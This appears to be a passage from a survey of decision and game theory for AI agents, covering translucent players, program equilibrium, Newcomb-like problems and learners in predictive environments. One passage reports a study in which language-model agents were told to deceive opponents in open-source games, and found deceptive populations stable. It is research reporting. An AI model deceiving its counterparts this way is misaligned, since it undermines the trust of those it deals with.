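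Suppose there are two states of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players cooperate. In one, to which you give probability *a*, a switch to defection would leak, and the closest state in which you switch is one where both players defect. In the other, you would defect alone. Your expected payoff from switching is 4 − 3*a*. Standard game theory is the special case in which the closest-state function changes only the strategy of the player who switches.

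### Strategies that no belief can justify

Game theorists often assume common belief in rationality: everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is, and so on. Halpern and Pass use a stronger condition, in which each player also believes that the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies. Their main theorem identifies the strategies that are consistent with this condition. They are the ones that remain after repeatedly removing every minimax-dominated strategy. A strategy σ is minimax dominated if some other strategy σ′ does better in its worst case than σ does in its best case:

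$$\min_{\tau} u(\sigma', \tau) > \max_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here τ ranges over what the other players might do. If the inequality holds, no belief about their reactions could justify σ. If it holds for no σ′, a player can justify σ by believing that the others are doing what is best for the player, and that they would respond to any switch from σ in the way that hurts the player most.

Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can yield 3, while defection can yield as little as 1. Defection survives too. In the Traveler's Dilemma from the first section, where two agents choose quality levels from 0 to 7, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself is 2. Every choice can yield at least 4, so the theorem removes no choices. Standard theory singles out the worst outcome in that game, but translucency alone allows every outcome, so it predicts very little.

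The theorem does rule out strategies in some games. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 always yields 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so nobody should announce 1. Once 1 is ruled out, announcing 2 yields exactly 2 and any higher number yields at least 2.5. This continues until only 10 is left.

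The same game shows why the players' beliefs about each other's rationality have to cover how each would respond if the other switched. Suppose both players announce 2. Either could get 2.5 by switching to 3, but might hold back for fear that the other would respond by dropping to 1, leaving the player who switched first with 1.5. Ordinary common belief in rationality allows this fear, but the stronger condition rules it out because announcing 1 is never rational. Programs that read each other's code can carry out such threats, so program equilibrium supports more outcomes.

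### Cooperation between strangers

People often cooperate in one-off, anonymous experiments. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) tried to explain this by assuming that people believe they are partly translucent. Each player in their model intends to cooperate and thinks that each other player will cooperate with probability β. The player also thinks that each other player would notice a change of plan with probability *a* and respond by defecting. Capraro and Halpern applied the model to four games and compared its predictions with six patterns from earlier experiments.

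In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means paying a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, and it is rational if *a*β*b* is greater than *c*. In experiments, people do cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger.

In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two travelers claim compensation for identical damaged luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. Suppose claims can run from 2 to 100 dollars and you are sure the other traveler will claim 100. With a bonus of 2 dollars, claiming 99 gets you 101 if the other traveler doesn't notice. If they notice and drop to 2, you get nothing. A detection probability of about 1% is enough to make you claim 100. With a bonus of 50 dollars, the probability has to be about 25%, which fits the finding that people cooperate less when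 the bonus is larger. These figures follow from the proof in a longer version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2014). The simplified condition for cooperation printed in both versions is too lenient when detection is unlikely. With the bonus of 2 dollars, it allows cooperation even when the detection probability *a* is 0 and claiming 99 would gain you a dollar.

In the third game, a public goods game, each player has a dollar and can put it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. If each dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to every player, contributing leaves you 50 cents worse off. But if β is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, switching to not contributing would cost you an expected 5 cents for each other player, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5. Contributing is therefore the better choice once there are more than ten others. People do contribute more in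 larger groups and when the return is higher.

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and the one with the lowest price takes the whole market, or splits it in a tie. A firm that cooperates by charging the top price makes sales only if all its rivals do the same. If it thinks each rival has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them will is 80% with one rival and about 17% with eight. Capraro and Halpern show that cooperating is irrational when this chance is lower than the minimum price divided by the top price. This fits the findings that cooperation falls as the number of firms or the minimum price rises.

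The fit is poorer for small markets. Suppose the top price is 100, the minimum is very low, and a firm is sure its rivals will charge 100 but thinks each would detect a price cut with probability 0.45. With one rival, the firm gets 50 by cooperating and expects 0.55 × 99, or about 54, by charging 99. With two rivals, it gets 33 by cooperating and expects about 30 by charging 99, because both rivals have to miss the cut. Adding a firm makes cooperation rational, the opposite of the experimental pattern.

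To turn these conditions into predictions, Capraro and Halpern assume that the population includes people with every combination of *a* and β. The model then predicts the direction in which cooperation should change, but not by how much. It also assumes that people expect others either to cooperate fully or defect fully, although many people in public goods experiments contribute half. Finally, it starts from people who already intend to cooperate, an assumption Capraro and Halpern base on experiments by David Rand and others in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly.

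Some rival theories do worse. In quantal response equilibrium, for example, people make mistakes but choose better strategies more often than worse ones. Defecting always earns more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this theory implies that people cooperate less than half the time. In one experiment, where the benefit was ten times the cost, nearly 80% cooperated. But a 2002 model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people also care about the total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, explains all six patterns too. So the patterns give no reason to prefer translucency to that model.

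Capraro and Halpern looked for a difference between translucency and Charness and Rabin's model in a game where a player decides who gains a sum of money and who loses the same amount. About one in six people strictly preferred to take the loss themselves, which Charness and Rabin's model doesn't predict. Translucency can explain this choice if people think their friends might find out and approve, but only by adding the value of approval to the payoffs. One attraction of the original account was that it needed only the monetary payoffs.

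### Whether leaks change the game

Halpern and Pass give several reasons not to model leaks as an extra stage in an ordinary game, even though players who can detect a change of plan and respond to it arguably aren't moving simultaneously. The modeler would have to specify how likely each leak is and how players react to it. A reaction could itself leak and prompt another, so a strategy would have to cover an endless sequence of reactions. It is also unclear what it means to intend an action if a leak might change your mind. Nigel Howard had run into a similar problem in the 1960s, when he let players choose responses to each other's strategies, then responses to those responses, and so on. Halpern and Pass avoid this by requiring only that players have beliefs about how others would react.

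This simplifies the analysis but doesn't show that the game is unchanged. If leaks are real, whether a player's beliefs are reasonable depends on how leaks happen and who can still respond to them, which the model leaves out. The reply works better for laboratory experiments, where strangers play through computers and nothing can leak. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring in beliefs from everyday life, where their faces can reveal their plans. They cite research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. On this account, though, people cooperate in the laboratory because of a mistake, and anyone who realized that *a* was zero would defect. Capraro and Halpern listed measuring *a* as future work.

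### Newcomb's predictor

Halpern and Pass's method can be applied to Newcomb's problem, though they don't mention it. Suppose you intend to take only the opaque box and expect to find a million dollars in it. If you were to take both boxes instead, the predictor would have foreseen this with probability *a* and left the opaque box empty. Taking both is then worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a* dollars, so you should take only the opaque box if *a* is at least 0.001.

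A CDT agent would reject this calculation, because its choice has no effect on what is in the box. It would accept the calculation for the two firms, because deciding to sue causes the leak and the leak causes the response. The closest-state function covers both cases because it doesn't specify why the others would have acted differently. Halpern and Pass thought the closest existing work was perhaps a 2003 paper by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a player's beliefs about the others depend on the player's own action, as they do in EDT.

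Capraro and Halpern came closer to Newcomb's problem when they discussed an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their thinking influenced the other player, although they know it doesn't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their model can be read as a formal version of this idea.

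In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (2017), Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, explicitly matched taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem with the assumption behind Nash equilibrium, and taking one box with the alternative that Halpern and Pass explored. Fourny also proved a connection to Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 idea of superrationality. Superrational players in a symmetric game expect to reason identically, so they consider only outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice and pick the best of these. Such a choice is never minimax dominated, because the worst case of any other choice is no better than the outcome when everyone makes that choice, which is no better than the superrational outcome.

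Fourny built on Hofstadter and on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had connected Newcomb's problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1992. Fourny also discussed translucent players with Halpern at a conference in 2017. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), he grouped Halpern and Pass's approach with Hofstadter's and Dupuy's as an alternative to both CDT and EDT, and suggested applying it to machines that know each other's code. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places translucency between fully independent choice and perfect prediction.

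Like the original theory, Capraro and Halpern's extension is parallel work. It had public funding from the Netherlands and the United States. Safety researchers have instead studied partial transparency through program equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs incomplete information about each other's code and found that more transparency led to more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

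## Programs that read or simulate each other

In Halpern and Pass's model, players only fear that others might learn of a change of plan. But if the players are computer programs, each can have the other's full source code. In a program game, every player submits a program that receives the other players' code as input and chooses an action, and these actions determine the players' payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

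Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have a final 10,000 dollars to donate and leave the decision to an open-source AI system. Both funds value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and, we assume, a dollar spent on the other town's streets at nothing. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But if one cleans streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could cooperate if each made its donation conditional on the other's, and publishing their code makes this possible.

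### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz also described it later, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else instead, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

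Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result describing all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. Programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, with each defecting if the opponent's code isn't exactly what it expects. The first player then gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. This is an equilibrium because a player who submitted a different program would get at most 1.

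These equilibria are fragile, because the two programs defect against each other if one programmer adds a space or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and two funds with different causes would probably need different code. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. In Filan's interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winning program had contained the right words but defected.

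Bárász and colleagues (2014) published a sturdier program, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove something about a search that depends on its own. This follows from Löb's theorem, which was mentioned earlier in connection with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. If there were a proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works when the programs check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. The drawback, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), is that it may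 be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Running the opponent's code

Running a program is easier than proving things about it. A player could submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its action, but if both players did this, each program would keep running the other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as input and copies the result.

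Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.01. Alice's program probably runs Bob's, which probably runs Alice's, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so they all cooperate.

Now suppose Bob switches to a program that defects against Alice's with probability *d*. Alice's program runs it on the same input that it gets in the real game, so Bob's program can't cooperate in simulations and defect for real. Alice's program therefore cooperates with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − ε)*d*. The simulated run and the real run use separate random draws, so Bob gets 3*q* on average when his program cooperates and 3*q* + 1 when it defects. Overall he gets

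$$3q + d = 3 - (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,d.$$

If Bob always defects and ε is 0.01, he gets 1.03 instead of 3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either, because his payoff falls steadily as *d* rises if ε is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, he neither gains nor loses by defecting. So the chance of a simulation must be at least 1/3 to keep Bob from gaining by defecting. The same threshold applied to the weight on the next round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and to the chance of being noticed for translucent players. The thresholds match because Oesterheld's program in effect plays tit for tat in imaginary rounds, where cooperating without looking takes the place of the first round.

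A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. With ε = 0.5, the average chain has only one simulation, but an opponent who always defects gets 2.5 while the program's owner gets 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the owner gets 0.99 against the same opponent. Filan found the long chains of simulations wasteful, and Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip to the answer.

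Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his simulating program and three proof-based ones all cooperate in any pairing. One of the three looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove against the simulating program, because that program either cooperates or copies its opponent's move in the simulation. Another also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates with such a program 1% of the time, so the check has to allow for that. The copy-testing program cooperates with none of the four.

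The simulating program also cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Oesterheld was not sure this is a mistake. An opponent's designer might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that meets the unconditional cooperator can't distinguish the real game from the second program's test.

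This work doesn't yet have a formal definition of "robust". Oesterheld said that a game theorist who came to the poster for the paper with Cooper and Conitzer found this strange. The compatibility results are good evidence of robustness in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but they don't cover games where designers could reasonably disagree about what counts as cooperating.

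### Several simulations at once

Oesterheld's original program doesn't extend easily to more than two players. With three players, if it simulated both opponents whenever it didn't stop at once, each run would start almost two more on average, and simulations would multiply faster than they ended. With ε = 0.01, the process would have only about a 1% chance of finishing. In some games the program can simulate just one opponent picked at random, but this isn't enough when it has to find out who defected first.

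Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoided this by having the programs take their random numbers from an input list. If the first number in the list is below ε, a program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulation therefore starts closer to the first number below ε than the program that ran it, so they all finish. The programs can respond to a whole simulated history of play, as players in a repeated game can respond to a real one. For small ε, the number of simulations grows so fast that the average running time is infinite, but most of them are duplicates, and storing the results makes the average finite.

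If all the programs receive the same list of random numbers, they all simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem here, showing that the programs can support any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets strictly more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The players must agree on a source of random numbers and a common ε. The programs must also punish anyone who uses private random numbers, because the others can't predict the result. Oesterheld described the extra coordination as a drawback of the new design. If players choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, but they no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

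Without a shared list, each program simulates a different history. This is a problem when two players have to punish a third together, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who steals some of the gold gets 14, and the honest pirates get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a theft.

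Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, based on a random number that the other programs never remove from their lists. Each of the other programs then finds a defection in all its simulations of the first pirate or in none, so running more simulations doesn't help. The other two independently detect the plan with probability 3/4 each, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by stealing instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

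Cooper and colleagues proved that no better method of simulation can fix this. Their result covers programs that use the other players' code only by running it, and that don't punish anyone by running forever. Each program has a depth, which is the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts, and it can detect a deviation only at a smaller depth than its own. Let *t* be the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose it defects whenever its depth is *t* or more. An undetected theft gains 4 pieces and a detected one loses only 1, so the second pirate's program has to detect theft, and therefore reach depth *t* + 1, at least 3/4 of the time. But the second pirate's program could then defect at depth *t* + 1 and above, and by the same reasoning the first would have to reach depth *t* + 2 at least 3/4 of the time. This contradicts the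 choice of *t*.

The copy-testing program doesn't have this difficulty, because Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers the pirates' game. Simulating programs therefore miss some equilibria that copy-testing programs can reach, but they don't depend on how the other program is written. They don't miss equilibria in every game. Cooper and colleagues also proved a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The pirates' game isn't one of these, because one lawyer is useless without another. Oesterheld thought it was still unclear whether simulating programs can reach every good outcome in two-player games.

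The program game came from economics and computer science, but academic researchers adopted its simulation-based version from outside academia. Cooper began the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the paper's acknowledgments list the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures as funders.

### When one player can look

Sometimes only one player has to simulate the other. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player has 3 dollars and can either keep them or send them to the second player, in which case they double to 6. The second player can then keep all 6 or return 4. Without simulation, the second player would keep all 6, so the first sends nothing.

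If the first player's program simulates the second's once and sends the money when the simulated split is fair, the second player does best with a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. That program earns an average of 2.25 dollars, against 2 for one that is always fair. If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both splits are fair, being greedy a quarter of the time earns an average of about 1.69 dollars, and the second player does best with a program that is always fair.

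Vojta Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which simulation costs money in *Game theory with simulation of other players* (2023). Suppose the first player in the same trust game can pay 30 cents to learn what the second is about to do. The second can't always be fair in equilibrium, because the first would then stop paying to simulate, and the second would gain by being greedy. In one equilibrium, the second player is greedy 10% of the time, while the first simulates two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money blindly. The first player averages $3.60 and the second $2, compared with $3 and $0 without simulation. If simulating costs more than 75 cents, the first player keeps the money instead. Even when simulating is cheap, there is also an equilibrium in which the second player is always greedy and the first never sends anything.

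In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the players a shared device that simulates an interaction between them. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players have such a device too, and so on. Each level is roughly like a round of a repeated game, so a full folk theorem again holds. Cooper and colleagues say their programs with shared random numbers achieve, very roughly, the same effect without a central device.

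### Language models that write the programs

Researchers outside FOCAL have tested whether language models can play program games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could understand an opponent's code. Models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments removed and the strategies' names replaced by meaningless ones. It still scored 84.2% when every name in the code was a random string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

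Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Over ten stages, the agents rewrote their programs after seeing their opponent's previous code. In each stage, the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

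In a simulated population where types with higher scores became more common, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents.

The study is better evidence that models can read strategic code than that reading it leads to cooperation. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could also cooperate through ordinary reciprocity. They inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple versions of tit for tat. Like the work at FOCAL, the study takes up a problem that others had posed. It cites Bárász and colleagues as well as Conitzer and Oesterheld, and it received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

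### Proofs that a computer can check

Researchers other than its founders have also taken up the proof-based branch. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues at ETH Zürich settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. Both programs search for proofs up to a given length. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

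The answer comes from a symmetry between "cooperate" and "defect", which are interchangeable labels because the programs never refer to payoffs. Swapping the labels everywhere turns each of DupocBot and CupodBot into the other, and turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever limit they share on the length of proofs.

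Two DupocBots cooperate when the limit is high enough, so by the same symmetry two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting. DupocBot also exploits CupodBot.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove.

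Some outcomes are still unknown, such as whether DupocBot cooperates with a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. A person reading the two programs can see that this proof search will fail and that the program will therefore cooperate. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to find a proof that the search fails, which may not fit within the length limit. Whether it fits depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradictions.

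### Rational designers and many equilibria

Conitzer and Oesterheld themselves raise the objection that the model "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". Alice and Bob choose their programs rationally, but the programs only follow instructions. The copy-testing program compares two pieces of text without working out which action would be better. Conitzer and Oesterheld reply that people are in the designers' position, so a theory for designers may be the appropriate one. That's reasonable when a person writes a program for a known game, but an agent that faces a new game after deployment has to work out a strategy for itself. They write that, ideally, a learning system would discover on its own that it could use something like Oesterheld's program.

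The original problem also returns when a program has to reason about its own choice. To exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally, a program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. If the program is in fact going to cooperate, it has to reason about an action it won't take. MIRI's agent choosing between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills has the same problem.

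The other objection is that program games add equilibria without determining which one the players will reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by submitting anything else. The two programs that split the gains 1.8 to 3.4 are also in equilibrium, as is the same pair with the roles reversed. If each player submits the program from the equilibrium that favours them, neither program finds the code it was written to cooperate with, so both defect. Oesterheld told Filan he had "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems, which game theorists often welcome, because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

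This second objection seems more serious for AI systems built by different companies. Better programs could make up for a designer's limited foresight, but they can't ensure that two designers aim for the same equilibrium when there are many. One response is to reveal less about the programs, for example only how similar they are. This can reduce the number of equilibria, and in some cases only good ones remain. Another response is to look for changes to the game that help everyone, no matter how the players would have played the original game.

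## Choosing when the environment predicts the choice

Anyone with a program's source code can predict what it will do, including people who want to take its money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits from predictable buyers that follow CDT. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

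If the buyer takes a box, it has a 25% chance of containing $3. The box is worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. An EDT agent works this out and buys nothing.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Before choosing, it gives probability *p*₁ to the seller having predicted that it would buy the first box, *p*₂ to the second box, and *p*₀ to neither. The first box contains money if she predicted the second box or neither, and the same goes for the second box with the roles reversed. The two chances of finding money add up to

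$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1,$$

so at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or more. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least 50 cents, and buys. It regrets the purchase at once, because having bought the box is evidence that the box is empty.

CDT agents leave Newcomb's problem with less money, and the standard defense is that the predictor left them an empty opaque box, so taking both boxes was the best they could do. That defense doesn't work here, since the buyer could have kept its dollar. The seller also has a reason to seek out CDT buyers, whereas few people would gain by setting up Newcomb's problem.

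In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it treats that purchase like any other future event, with an expected loss of 25 cents. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

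The seller can profit even if her predictions are much less accurate. Suppose she is right only 51% of the time about which box a CDT agent will buy, and she puts $2.02 in the other box. The agent still expects to gain at least a cent, but on average the seller gains a cent.

### Replies from defenders of causal decision theory

A buyer who picks a box with a coin toss that the seller can't foresee finds money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, because it values the toss at the average of the two boxes. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin toss, and then a CDT agent would avoid tossing. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has read its code, she can predict its choice. People are somewhat predictable too. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61%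 more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Schwarz replies that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack the wrong version of CDT. Their buyer judges the boxes by what it believed before it started deliberating. In the version Schwarz prefers, an option has to look best at the moment of choice. An agent about to buy either box expects that box to be empty, so it would rather buy the other. An agent about to buy nothing expects both boxes to be full, so it would rather buy one. Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent.

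If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitively better to buy nothing, but could also understand the view that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any option. This reply avoids recommending a loss, but it gives no advice to predictable programs, the agents for which the problem matters most. An earlier paper, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also denies that such instability is a problem for CDT, and draws on Brian Skyrms's model of how an agent's beliefs change as it deliberates.

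A different defence is possible against the sure loss, because it takes two decisions to produce. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* examines another sequence in which a CDT agent loses. You take one of three boxes arranged in a cycle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box you will end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. The next box is therefore worth $100 more than yours whether or not you are going to swap. If you are going to keep your box, it is empty and the next one contains $100. If you are going to swap, your box contains the debt and the next one is empty. A CDT agent therefore always swaps and ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even.

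According to Schwarz, Gallow answers that a person at different times is like several people, who can each choose rationally and still do badly as a group. Schwarz doubts this, because here the earlier and later selves want exactly the same thing. He argues that the set-up favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even someone who dismisses all arguments from sequences of decisions still has to deal with the first version of their offer, which involves only one decision.

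They also considered a CDT agent that acts on Tuesday as it would have committed on Monday to act. It would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but it would still lose money when the seller offers only the boxes. It would also behave oddly in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had decided whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined the agent, it would take one box, because it would have wanted to commit to doing so then. Without that earlier decision, it would take two.

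Risk aversion may also help. A CDT agent that thinks each box has an even chance of containing money sees a purchase as a gamble between gaining $2 and losing $1, which it would decline if it were sufficiently risk-averse. *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* defends CDT along these lines in closely related cases, but concedes that risk aversion can't be the whole answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer specified a risk-neutral buyer, and their seller could raise the prize to almost $4 and still make a profit.

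The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer several sets of beliefs instead of one. Under one set, the first box is probably empty, and under another, the second is. If the buyer judges each option by the beliefs that make it look worst, both purchases look like losses, so it buys nothing. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the buyer believes. For this rule, they cite Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, who had interpreted it in terms of game theory.

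Philosophers and statisticians still defend CDT in Newcomb's problem itself. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that researchers could set up a real version, using ordinary statistical patterns to predict people's choices. With the usual prizes, EDT agents would take one box if the predictor were right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal thinks everyone should see on reflection that taking both is correct in such a case. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts, and then you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Your choice might therefore cause the million to be there, so a CDT agent would take one box. The simulation argument is a good answer to stories about infallible predictors, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can be far from infallible.

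Safety researchers have made similar arguments against CDT. In a forum post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski of MIRI argued that CDT agents are open to sure losses, and referred to Oesterheld and Conitzer's work. Their paper cites Soares and Fallenstein on agents whose code others can read. The National Science Foundation funded the paper and a philosophy journal published it, so a question that safety researchers cared about reached an older academic debate.

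### Learners that settle for less

Many AI systems learn from experience instead of reasoning from a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what standard learning algorithms do when the environment responds to the learner's policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action. One example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which to expect, careful driving may work better. But once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, some will cut them off, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe.

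In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability *p* of taking only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability *p*. Taking one box yields 10*p* on average and taking both yields 5 + 10*p*, so the learner's average reward is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. If its policy settles, it settles on always taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

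Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one isn't. They proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate and, in the long run, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the first condition if they keep exploring, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face rewards that change smoothly with the policy. Every environment with such rewards has at least one ratifiable policy, but the learner may not be able to reach it.

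One obstacle is that some algorithms can't mix their actions. In Death in Damascus, a standard problem in decision theory, Death has predicted your policy and waits in the city where you are more likely to be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Damascus or Aleppo with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff and otherwise explores at random, so it can't settle on an even split and never converges. Softmax learners can mix because they choose actions with probabilities that rise with the estimated payoffs. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

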